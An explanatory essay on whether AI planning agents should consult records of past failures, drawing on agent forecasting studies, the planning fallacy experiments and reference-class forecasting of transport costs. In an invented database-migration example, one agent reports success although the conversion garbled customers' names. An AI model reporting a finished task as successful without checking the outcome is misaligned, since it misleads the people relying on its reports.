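# Should planning agents consult records of their own past failures before committing?

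## What does it mean for an agent to consult its past failures before committing?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reading the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds in its glossary that an agent makes plans, handles uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents. By default, an agent does not remember earlier tasks. Developers can change that by saving records of those tasks and adding the relevant records to the model's input when a new task arrives, a step called retrieval.

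An agent that consults its past failures before committing checks records of how earlier attempts at similar tasks ended, and why some of them failed, before it begins work that takes a lot of resources or is hard to reverse. Human planners do something similar when they take what psychologists call the outside view, forecasting from how similar plans turned out rather than from the details of the present plan (the inside view).

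### A database migration

In an invented case, a company asks a coding agent to move its customer database to a new database program. The agent has records of ten earlier migrations, four of which failed. In two, a large table stayed locked so long that the connection timed out. In the third, the disk filled up halfway through. The fourth ran to the end without an error and the agent reported success, but the conversion had garbled the accented letters in customers' names, which staff noticed three days later.

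The agent's plan is the sequence of steps it intends to take: copy the table definitions, convert the data, compare row counts, and switch the company's website over to the new database. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies writing out a plan as an action in its own right, because the text guides what the agent does later.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: what the agent saw, what it did and how it ended. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) gives the usual notation,

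τ = (q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T),

where q is the task instruction, each a is an action and each o is the observation that follows it. In the migration, q is the company's request, a₁ might be a command that lists the tables, and o₁ is the list that comes back. How the attempt ended needs checking separately. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment: an agent may close by reporting that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The garbled names are a case of this. Had the company relied on the agent's closing message, its file would show seven successes and three failures, and every later forecast drawn from it would be a little too hopeful.

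Commitment is the point at which an agent begins to use resources on a plan or take actions that are hard to undo. A long task can have more than one such point. Reading the table definitions takes almost no time. Converting the data takes hours of machine time, which the company loses if the run fails. Switching the website over is harder to undo, because customers' new orders then go into the new database and the company can't simply return to the old one. An agent that reads its record before the conversion can still avoid both the wasted machine time and a bad switch, while one that reads it between the conversion and the switch can avoid only the bad switch.

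Consulting past failures before committing differs from retrying a failed task, which was the subject of much of the early work on agent memory. In Reflexion, as *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) summarises it, the agent reflects in writing on a failed attempt and uses the text as feedback for its next decisions. That agent has already failed once and has evidence about the same task, whereas an agent facing a new migration has not yet failed at it but must judge whether the old migrations resemble it at all. Good results from retrying are therefore weak evidence that consulting a record in advance works. Hu and colleagues mention in passing a closer match, a system that retrieves memories of earlier tasks only once, at the start of a new one.

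### What a failure record can hold, and what it is for

A failure record can take three forms. Raw trajectories are the logs themselves. Lessons are short written statements that an agent or a person distils from one or more trajectories. Counts tally how attempts ended. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, similarly separates storage, which keeps one entry per run with minimal change, from reflection, which keeps critiques and corrective insights. It adds a further stage that compresses many similar trajectories into general schemas.

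For the ten migrations, the raw form is ten long logs. A lesson might be "Convert large tables in batches, or the lock will time out." The count is six successes and four failures, two due to locks, one to disk space and one to text encoding. The logs preserve details that nobody thought to write down, but the agent has to find the relevant part. A lesson is quick to read, but it depends on somebody's diagnosis, which may be wrong, and doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Counts show how often each problem occurs but give little information about the mechanism.

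An agent can use the record in two ways. It can estimate a base rate, the share of past attempts of a given kind that succeeded, to help decide whether to start. It can also identify causes of failure, which help it change the plan, for example by converting in batches, checking the disk, or comparing a sample of names before and after. To calculate the base rate, the agent needs records of its successes as well as its failures, because a list of four failures doesn't show whether there were ten attempts or four hundred. A reliable estimate also requires more cases than most agents will have. With six successes in ten attempts, a standard 95% interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 31% to 83%.

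The two uses also interfere with each other. If the new plan converts tables in batches, the two lock failures may no longer be a fair guide, and the true chance of success is perhaps better than six in ten. This reasoning is sound up to a point, but a planner can explain away every past failure this way and end up as confident as if there had been none.

### Two judgments to make before starting

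A feasibility judgment is an agent's estimate, made before it starts a task, of the probability that it will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, write this probability as P(agent succeeds on t | I), where t is the task and I is the information the agent has when it makes the estimate. When the coding agents in their experiments made forecasts before starting, I consisted of the task description and the existing code. An agent that consults a record of its past failures adds that record to I.

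The probability here reflects variation between runs as well as the agent's ignorance. Anthropic points out that model outputs vary from run to run, so an agent might succeed at one task 90% of the time and at another 50%. A single run therefore does not prove a task infeasible if it fails, or safe if it succeeds.

A risk judgment is an estimate of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Two migrations can each have a 60% chance of success and still carry very different risks. Failure in one might fill a disk and waste an hour, while failure in the other might corrupt names that the company then prints on several thousand invoices. Research on agents has concentrated on the feasibility judgment, largely because it is easier to score.

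### Scoring the forecasts

Researchers score forecasts on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, so about 70% of the tasks an agent rates at 70% should succeed. Kaddour and colleagues use "overconfidence" to mean the mean forecast minus the base rate. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail.

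Suppose the agent forecasts the outcomes of five new migrations three times, first before it reads any record, then after it reads only the counts, and finally after it reads why the earlier attempts failed. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that it has not yet changed its plans and that three of the five migrations succeed.

| Migration | Outcome | No record | Counts only | Counts and causes |
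|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| B | success | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| C | success | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| D | failure | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| E | failure | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Mean forecast | | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Overconfidence | | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AUROC | | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Brier score | | 0.317 | 0.239 | 0.140 |

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) sets out the simplest way to compute it, which is to pair every success with every failure. A pair scores 1 if the success had the higher forecast, ½ if they tie, and 0 if the failure had the higher one. The AUROC is the average over all pairs, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The three successes (A, B and C) and two failures (D and E) make six pairs.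 With no record, A's forecast is higher than both D's and E's (2 points), B's ties with D's and is higher than E's (1.5), and C's is lower than both (0). The total is 3.5 out of 6, or 0.58.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better. With no record, the score is (0.05² + 0.10² + 0.20² + 0.90² + 0.85²) / 5 = 0.317, and nearly all of that comes from the two confident forecasts on migrations that failed.

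When the agent learned that only six in ten earlier migrations had succeeded, it took 0.28 off every forecast. This removed its overconfidence and improved its Brier score by a quarter. But the order of the five forecasts did not change, and neither did the AUROC. The agent still rates D, which will fail, above C, which will succeed, because it has learned how often migrations fail but nothing about which ones. An agent that ignored the details and forecast 0.60 every time would get a Brier score of 0.240, which is practically the same. The agent gets better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones only in the last column, where knowing the causes of past failures lets it lower its forecast for E far more than for A.

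The meteorologist Glenn Brier knew of this property when he proposed the score. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example of ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts score 0.19 on a scale twice as long as the modern one, while forecasting 30% every time scores 0.42. Brier accepted that a forecaster earns credit for recognising an unusually wet or dry period even if he cannot tell one occasion within it from another. AUROC, by contrast, does not measure calibration, so badly calibrated forecasts can score as well as good ones, as Glahn (2004) objected in discussing the verification of weather forecasts. An agent that gave 0.99 to every success and 0.98 to every failure would have a perfect AUROC, but its forecasts would be useless for deciding what to attempt.

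The same gap appears with real models. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to estimate whether finished code changes were correct, then asked again with an instruction to look for bugs first. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug hunt lowered confidence by 0.11 on changes that worked and by 0.12 on changes that did not. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success across groups of forecasts, fell from 0.42 to 0.30, while AUROC, which measures how well the forecasts separate working changes from faulty ones, went from 0.58 to 0.55. A routine statistical rescaling of the original forecasts, without the bug hunt, reduced calibration error to 0.01. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did lower their confidence more on the faulty changes, which helps distinguish them from working ones, but with 100 tasks the difference was not statistically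 significant.

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a closer parallel to a failure record. Models answered 50 quiz questions with stated confidence, then saw their scored history before each new question, including their running accuracy and a label such as "overconfident". For OpenAI's o3-mini, this history alone reduced calibration error from 0.101 to 0.080, but it also lowered AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.720 to 0.684. Across the four models tested, AUROC fell for two and rose for two. These were single questions, not long tasks, but the result suggests that better calibration does not necessarily mean better judgment about particular cases.

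### Three claims that need separate evidence

The case for consulting failures therefore contains three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a record improves an agent's forecasts, that it improves its decisions, and that it helps the agent complete more tasks. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, draws part of this distinction for weather forecasting, separating a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happened, from its value, or how much it benefits people who use it to make decisions.

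The five migrations show that a forecast can improve in quality without becoming more valuable. Suppose a failed migration loses three times what a successful one gains. Starting is then worthwhile only if p > 3(1 − p), that is, if the probability of success p exceeds 0.75. With no record, the agent starts all five, gains 3 and loses 6. With the counts, it refuses all five and breaks even, which is a real improvement. With the causes, it starts A and B and gains 2. But if a failure loses only as much as a success gains, the threshold drops to 0.5 and the agent starts all five both before and after it reads the counts, so its forecasts improve without changing its behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports something close to the agent that refuses every migration. When models were offered paid coding contracts with a penalty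 for failure, some models' profits rose sharply with experience, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts, while their AUROC rose only slightly.

An agent needs more than better forecasts to succeed at more tasks. Hathidara trained a small agent to state its confidence at every step of household tasks in a text-based game. Both calibration and early AUROC improved, though Hathidara attributes much of the calibration gain to the agent learning the base rate. The share of tasks it completed stayed at about 20%. This is to be expected when training targets the forecast, since knowing that a plan will probably fail does not fix it. In the migration case, the number of successes rises only if the agent uses the record to change what it does, for example by converting in batches so that D succeeds.

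Selective starting can hide this. The agent that starts only migrations A and B completes both, so its success rate is higher than that of the agent that starts all five and completes three, but it completes one fewer migration.

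## Why do people plan as if their past failures did not apply?

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan despite knowing that most projects like it ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), observing that scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take even after repeatedly missing their own schedules. They thought wishful thinking explained some of this, but the error often persists even when planners are penalized for it.

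Kahneman and Tversky traced the error to people's habit of relying mainly on singular information, which describes the case at hand, rather than distributional information, which describes how similar cases turned out. For the sales of a new novel, the plot and the author's reputation are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. People rely mainly on singular information even when they have little of it. Kahneman and Tversky called planning this way the internal approach, now better known as the inside view.

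The inside view tends to produce optimistic plans because small risks add up. A building opens on time only if suppliers deliver, workers don't strike and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but there are many of them. If ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A planner can therefore judge each risk correctly and still be far too confident about the whole plan. Adding a safety margin seldom helps enough, because the new estimate stays close to the old one. The outside view avoids this problem because the time similar projects took already includes their delays, whatever caused them.

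Kahneman and Tversky thought that people are more likely to neglect the outcomes of similar projects when their own looks unique, and that knowing a project in detail or being deeply involved in it makes it look unique. If so, the people who know a plan best are especially likely to overlook how such plans usually end.

### The curriculum committee

Kahneman saw this happen in a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education, as he recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'*. One member, Seymour Fox, was a dean of education and an expert in curriculum development. After a year of weekly meetings, the group had an outline and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked everyone to estimate how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 years, according to LitCharts' study guide to Kahneman's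 2011 book (*Part 3 Chapter 23*).

Kahneman then asked Fox, whose own estimate moments earlier had been much like everyone else's, how similar teams had fared. As *The outside view* reproduces the exchange, Fox replied that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of no team that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the current team slightly below average.

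Fox remembered the base rate but did not use it until somebody asked, and even then the group carried on with the project. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), in a passage reprinted in the blog post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, reports that nobody disputed the relevance of Fox's figures. But nobody wanted to draw the embarrassing conclusion that the project should stop, and the forecast was "quietly dropped". The team had already worked for a year when Kahneman asked, which is unlikely to have made stopping easier. The book took eight years, and the ministry's schools never used it. One participant's anecdote can't show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that a record may not be enough, because planners can fail to think of a base rate and can also carry on after hearing and accepting it.

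### What students predicted and what happened

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on university students in five studies. They first telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. The students predicted an average of 33.9 days but took an average of 55.5. These averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so they understate the delay. Only 30% finished by their predicted date. When the researchers asked how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as possible, the students' average answer was 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished by then.

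The students' forecasts were too short overall but still informative. Students who expected to take longer than their classmates generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

In the second study, 104 students forecast when they would finish everyday jobs such as essays and bicycle repairs. They were on average 74% certain of finishing their academic projects on time, but 37% of those projects met the forecast. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest, which makes it unlikely that they were only trying to make a good impression. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin note in *Backward planning* (2016) that later researchers have found that people also underestimate how long many other personal, academic and work-related tasks will take.

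Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of each student's thoughts were about plans for the project and 3% were about obstacles that might arise. Another 7% were about past experience, nearly all of it with projects that had gone well. Past problems accounted for 1% of all thoughts.

These figures probably understate what influences a forecast, since people don't seem to report everything that affects their predictions. In the next experiment, students with a two-week deadline predicted finishing four days later than students with a one-week deadline, yet only 4% of participants mentioned the deadline among their thoughts. The think-aloud study also found no sign that students who mentioned the past made better predictions, though too few did to test this properly.

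### Recalling the past, with and without a link to the present

The fourth study tested directly whether recall helps. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, to finish within one or two weeks. The computer recorded when each student finished, without the students' knowledge.

One group simply made a prediction. A second group first wrote down how far ahead of the deadline they had finished similar assignments in the past, and the researchers told them to keep this in mind. A third group did the same, but before predicting, they also worked out the date they would finish the tutorial if they kept to their usual habit, and described a plausible course of events, based on their experience, that would lead them to finish then.

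| | No recall | Plain recall | Tied recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average error in either direction, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Mentioned past experience when predicting | 2% | 12% | 13% |

Recalling past finishing times alone made almost no difference to students' predictions. Students reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but those in the recall-only group then predicted finishing this assignment about five days early. They did not use what they remembered to make the prediction.

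Tied recall removed the students' optimism on average, because some became too pessimistic and offset those who were still too optimistic. Twice as many finished by their predicted date as in the group without recall, but the typical error stayed at about two days. The counts alone had much the same effect on the agent in the migration example. The students' finishing times did not differ significantly between the groups.

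It is not clear that the students used their past experience, because the finishing times they remembered did not correlate significantly with the ones they predicted in any group. Relying on those memories would also have misled them. They remembered finishing earlier assignments a day before the deadline, which for this task would have meant taking about nine days on average, but they took about seven. Either they remembered the earlier assignments wrongly or those assignments were a poor comparison for a one-hour tutorial. Buehler and colleagues concluded that they did not yet have compelling evidence that people can use their memories to forecast more accurately.

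Tied recall may have worked only because it made students imagine a slower course of events. The experiment had no group that imagined one without consulting the past, so it cannot separate the effect of recall from that of imagination. The thesis students' worst-case forecasts suggest that imagination could account for much of the effect. Those forecasts were also less biased than the ordinary ones but no more accurate, even though nobody had asked the students to recall anything.

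### Explaining failures away

Buehler and colleagues suspected that people explain their past failures in ways that make them seem irrelevant to the present. In their hypothetical example, an academic takes home a full briefcase every Friday and never finishes the work in it. He blames last weekend's failure on a visit from his in-laws. This weekend they are away, so he expects to finish everything.

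His explanation may be true, but it removes only one cause among many. If ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of spoiling the weekend, ruling one out lowers the overall risk from 40% to 37%.

The students' own explanations fit this pattern. In the think-aloud study, participants explained one time they had finished later than they predicted and one time a friend had. On seven-point scales, raters judged the reasons students gave for their own lateness to be more temporary (4.7 against 3.8) and more specific to the one project (4.2 against 3.6) than the reasons they gave for a friend's. After the tutorial, students who had finished late also rated their reasons as more temporary than students who had finished on time did. Neither comparison proves that the students were making excuses. In the think-aloud study, they chose which failure to describe and may have picked an unusual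 one. In the tutorial comparison, people with more settled lives may both finish on time and have more stable reasons for it.

People consider past failures more readily when they predict someone else's performance than when they predict their own. In the last of the five studies, 123 new students each predicted when one of the tutorial students would finish. Among those who saw that student's past finishing times but not their plans, 73% referred to the past when explaining their forecast, compared with 2% of the students forecasting for themselves. These observers predicted 8.8 days, against an actual average of 6.8, so they were too pessimistic and no more accurate overall. Observers who saw only the other student's plans still predicted 8.0 days, so the observers' caution came mostly from judging somebody else's work and only slightly from the record.

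### Do people remember their failures correctly?

In describing the planning fallacy, Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people have useful memories of past tasks but neglect them. In 2005, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed instead that the memories are wrong. If people remember past tasks as shorter than they were, even a forecast that follows memory faithfully will be too short.

Dale Griffin and Roger Buehler, two of the researchers behind the 1994 experiments, replied in a published comment. By Roy and colleagues' account, they objected that their theory makes no prediction in many of the areas where the memory explanation seemed to do better, so evidence from those areas cannot count against it. Roy and colleagues answered that they had never claimed only one theory could be right. They thought underestimation almost certainly has several causes, and argued that neglect of memories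 cannot fully explain it if those memories are themselves biased.

Some later evidence favours the memory explanation. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks of one to fifteen minutes. People overestimated those under two minutes and underestimated longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting. Predictions that draw on memory would produce this match, but so could a general difficulty in judging time. *The role of prior task experience in temporal misestimation* reports a different error, in which people rely too heavily on the task they have just done. After a long task, they overestimated how long a similar but shorter one would take.

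A more practical test is whether correcting people's memories improves their forecasts. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) told students how long they had taken on an earlier task before the students predicted how long a similar one would take. One experiment used paper counting and another used essay writing. In a third, they told people in places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades how long others took on average. Roy and colleagues found that accuracy improved in all three experiments. Tied recall had not improved accuracy in 1994, so measured times seem to help where recollections do not.

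The disagreement may partly reflect differences in the tasks studied. In her doctoral dissertation, *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) points out that the memory researchers mostly studied tasks that people complete in one sitting, while Buehler and colleagues studied projects spread over days or weeks. A student may misjudge how many minutes an exercise took but still know that she hands in most essays the night before they are due. In Friesdorf's data, the delays people remembered mostly did not differ significantly from the delay on their next project, which gives little sign of biased memory for longer work. However, she had no objective records of the earlier projects and could compare the remembered delays with only one new project per person.

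### What an accurate record can repair

An accurate written record will fix the problem if planners misremember their past, but it will change little if they know their past and set it aside. An AI agent with complete logs and a reliable check on how each attempt ended need not misremember how long its earlier migrations took, though it can still explain the failures away.

Friesdorf's six studies, with 1,747 participants, suggest that people need a deliberate procedure to use past experience in their forecasts. In the first two, participants reported how late they usually finished compared with their own predictions. On average they said they finished slightly late, but reporting this before forecasting a new project did not make the forecast later. The other four studies used a simplified form of reference-class forecasting, a method developed for large construction projects. Participants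 listed several similar past projects, recalled how far each had finished from its predicted date, and used this to make a new prediction. Forecasts became less optimistic in three of the four.

Buehler supervised the dissertation, so it is not a fully independent check on the 1994 results, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Although people's new forecasts were better, they often bore little relation to their own histories, and Friesdorf suggests that people were making a rough adjustment for lateness in general. In the last study, participants who only made a prediction finished 0.7 days late on average, while those who followed the procedure finished 0.4 days early.

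## How does reference-class forecasting use past outcomes, and how accurate is it?

Reference-class forecasting predicts how a project will turn out from the recorded outcomes of similar finished projects. Friesdorf's participants used a simplified version with a rough allowance for lateness, which the full method calculates. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the full method in 1977 as a remedy for the planning fallacy, but warned that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically. Its best-known use since then has been forecasting the cost of roads and railways.

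### From past cases to a forecast

In 2003, Dan Lovallo and Kahneman described the method for business readers in five steps, which *The outside view* reproduces. Their main example is a film studio forecasting ticket sales.

The studio begins by choosing a reference class, such as recent films of the same genre with similar stars and budgets. The choice is harder for a chemical company that plans to make olefins, a raw material for plastics, by a new process. Lovallo and Kahneman suggest that other chemical plants built around new processes may be a better reference class than existing olefin plants, because the newness of the process may affect the outcome more than the product does.

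A larger reference class gives a more reliable distribution but includes less similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate this with a forecast of a new book's sales. The author's own earlier books are the natural comparison, but the new one could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. Hardcover novels are plentiful but too varied. Books on the same topic might be the best compromise. Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by predicting a different quantity. For example, the percentages by which two unrelated technologies exceeded their development budgets are easier to compare than their development costs.

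The studio then looks up how the films in its class sold. In the example they took $40 million on average, with 10% selling less than $2 million of tickets and 5% more than $120 million. It guesses where the new film will fall in that range, say at $95 million, and estimates how reliable its guesses are. Lovallo and Kahneman express reliability as a correlation r between guesses and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the last step the studio moves its guess towards the class average, and the less reliable the guess, the further it moves:

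forecast = class average + r × (guess − class average)

With r = 0.6, the forecast is 40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40) = $73 million. Lovallo and Kahneman published a figure of $62 million because they removed 0.6 of the gap between the guess and the average, when they should have kept 0.6 of it. Under their formula, a studio with perfect foresight (r = 1) would discard its guess and forecast the $40 million average, which contradicts their own rule.

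Even a forecaster who isn't biased towards optimism needs the correction. Kahneman and Tversky imagine an editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of recent books of its type. The editor will probably predict sales in the top 5%. Such predictions will be too high on average, because sales depend on much besides the quality of a manuscript. If editors' impressions had no relation to sales, the best forecast for every manuscript would be the class average.

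### Choosing a budget for a road or a railway

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) shortens the procedure to three steps: choose the class, establish the distribution of its outcomes, and compare the new project with that distribution. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, had worked out the practical details with the consultancy Cowi for the UK Department for Transport. From August 2004, local authorities that wanted government money for transport projects had to use this method to correct their cost estimates.

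The distribution here is of cost overruns, meaning the percentage by which a project's final cost exceeded the estimate, after removing inflation. The class for roads contained 172 finished projects. In 40% of them the overrun was 10% or less, and in 80% it was 32% or less. Planners decide how large a risk of overrun they will accept and read off the percentage that they must add to their estimate, called the uplift. If F(u) is the share of past projects with an overrun of at most u, and α is the accepted risk, the uplift is the value of u for which F(u) = 1 − α, and

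budget = estimate × (1 + u).

| Accepted risk of overrun | Roads | Rail | Bridges and tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% | 23% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% | 55% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% | not stated |

A road with an estimate of £100 million therefore needs a budget of £115 million if its planners accept an even chance of overrun, £132 million for a 20% chance and £145 million for a 10% chance. Going from 50% to 20% costs £17 million. Going from 20% to 10% costs another £13 million, although it removes only a third as much risk. For a metro line estimated at £300 million, the three budgets are £420 million, £471 million and £504 million. (Flyvbjerg's text gives £504 million as the budget for a 20% risk, but that sum matches the 68% uplift for a 10% risk.)

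Every road gets the same uplift, so the method can't distinguish a well-planned road from a badly planned one, just as the counts alone couldn't distinguish one migration from another. But uplifts can change the cost ranking of projects from different classes. A £90 million railway looks cheaper than a £100 million road, but at a 20% risk of overrun, the railway needs a budget of £141 million and the road £132 million.

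Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% row to investors with many projects, reasoning that savings on some will cover overruns on others. This is a little optimistic, because a few very large overruns pull the average above the midpoint. The average overruns he reports are 20% for roads, 45% for rail and 34% for bridges and tunnels, all higher than the uplifts in that row. An investor who adds 15% to each of a hundred similar roads should expect to run short overall. For a stand-alone project with no extra money available, Flyvbjerg recommends accepting only a 10% to 20% risk of overrun. People who run AI agents face a similar choice, since a company can absorb some failures among a hundred cheap coding runs more easily than one failure on its live customer database.

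The published figures were much less useful for software. The uplift for IT projects ranged from 10% to 200%, so a system estimated at £1 million might need anything from £1.1 million to £3 million.

### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of the uplifts was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the business case for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 for the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup thought the estimate looked rigorous because the promoter had used a database of costs and compared the line with other British light rail schemes.

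Applying the rail uplifts nevertheless gave a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance. The record of earlier railways therefore suggested that the promoter was more likely than not to overspend. Arup added that even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts apply to estimates made when the decision to build is taken, and the tram had not yet reached that stage.

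Edinburgh's trams began running in 2014, three years late, after the city had spent £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. The route had changed, so the comparison with the 2004 estimate is rough. The reference-class forecast gave a much better warning than the promoter's own detailed estimate, but it was still far too low. It allowed a one-in-five chance of overrun, so an overrun alone doesn't make it wrong, but the final cost was almost two and a half times the base estimate, and Flyvbjerg's figures put only one railway in ten above 1.68 times. He concedes that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any in the record.

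### Does it forecast better than other methods?

In 2006 Flyvbjerg supported the claim of greater accuracy mainly with psychological experiments. In one, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Students first asked about their own and their peers' entrance scores gave ratings 20% lower on average. This shows that outside information reduces overconfidence in a group, but not that individual students could predict their own position any better. Buehler's recall experiment had the same weakness. In a McKinsey Quarterly example, an investment group expected a return of about 50% from a project, then found that its forecast was more than double the figure for similar investments. The article presents this as a useful check, but the comparison alone doesn't show which figure was more accurate.

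*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) tested the method more directly by comparing forecasts with results from real projects. It compared reference-class forecasting with the most common traditional methods, including Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates the project many times with randomly varied costs and durations, and earned value management, which projects the final cost and date from the work completed so far. Reference-class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. Monte Carlo simulation is a strong baseline because it already accounts for many small risks adding up, though it includes only the risks that somebody thought to put in.

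Outside that comparison, the evidence is thin for such a popular method. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, a case study of an Australian road authority, found little empirical work on how accurate the method is or how it compares with other ways of estimating cost. It identifies the shortage of similar projects with accurate cost records as the main practical difficulty. *The outside view* describes a 2012 private equity study by Lovallo and colleagues in which a reference class gave better results than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. An agent that retrieves the three past attempts most like its present task is using analogies of this kind, and three cases are far too few for a distribution of outcomes.

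Forecasting tournaments, in which many people predict the same political events, offer evidence on a larger scale. In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues reported on a four-year series sponsored by the US intelligence community. Forecasters with less than an hour of training had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those with none. The training taught them to look for comparison classes and to use other techniques, so the gain can't be credited to comparison classes alone.

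Whether the method has curbed overruns is a separate question from whether it forecasts well, and overruns are a poor measure of success because a larger budget reduces them without lowering costs. If a road expected to cost £100 million ends up costing £120 million, it is 20% over the original estimate but £12 million under a budget with the 32% uplift, and the authority has saved nothing. A fall in overruns after 2004 would therefore show that budgets had become more realistic, but only data on final costs could show that planners had chosen or managed projects better. Final costs could even rise, because builders tend to spend a reserve once they know it is there. Flyvbjerg accepts this danger and recommends tight contracts and careful cost control alongside the uplifts.

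### Dissimilar projects and deliberate underestimates

Peter Love and Lavagnon Ika, who study construction projects, object that projects differ too much in scope, contract and setting for one distribution to represent them. They also argue that many overruns result from changes to what the client wants built, which a cost forecaster could not have foreseen.

Projects do differ, but that is a weaker objection when a planner only has to set a budget. Flyvbjerg groups projects whose risks of overrun are statistically similar, even if the overruns have different causes. If clients usually ask for changes halfway through, the next client probably will too, and the budget needs to cover them. The objection is stronger when a planner wants to know why projects fail and what to do differently, because an average over dissimilar projects doesn't explain either.

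Flyvbjerg also argues that poor data and models don't explain the overruns. If they did, errors would fall about equally on both sides of zero and would shrink as forecasting techniques improved. Instead, costs exceeded estimates on average for every type of project, and accuracy did not improve over the 70 years for which he had data.

He attributes this to optimism, which is an honest mistake, and to strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to win approval. He had raised the second explanation in *Delusions of Success*, a comment on Lovallo and Kahneman's article of the same name. He praised the article but thought it had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts. Cities compete for national funds, and a city that submits an honest estimate may lose to one that doesn't, so planners in that position don't want an accurate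 method.

For planners who deliberately mislead, Flyvbjerg recommends independent review and penalties, including criminal ones in extreme cases. He also says that reference-class forecasting bypasses human bias, including deliberate bias, by going straight to outcomes. That is only partly true of the uplifts, because they are percentages added to the planners' own estimate. A promoter who knows that the ministry will add 57% can submit a lower estimate to begin with. Past overruns would then no longer be a fair guide, because they were measured against estimates that nobody had lowered to offset an uplift.

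*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* goes further and calls attempts to counteract bias futile. It follows officials as they draw up a budget with the method, and argues that bias is unavoidable because people can't put a cost on a project without first taking some partial view of it. Observing officials is a good way to find where judgment enters a supposedly mechanical procedure. But to be worth using, the method needs to produce smaller errors than the alternatives, not remove all judgment, and Batselier and Vanhoucke's comparison is better evidence of whether it does.

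### Which class does a case belong to?

Every case belongs to many classes, and past outcome rates differ between them. In 1876 the logician John Venn asked for the probability that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to both the class of fifty-year-old Englishmen and the class of people with consumption, which have different survival rates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class.

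The choice of reference class can affect the length of a prison sentence. After customs officers caught Charles Shonubi bringing heroin through New York's JFK Airport in 1991, his sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier, undetected trips. Prosecutors estimated this from the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport over the same period. Legal scholars still dispute whether that was the right reference class, or why nationality and airport should define it.

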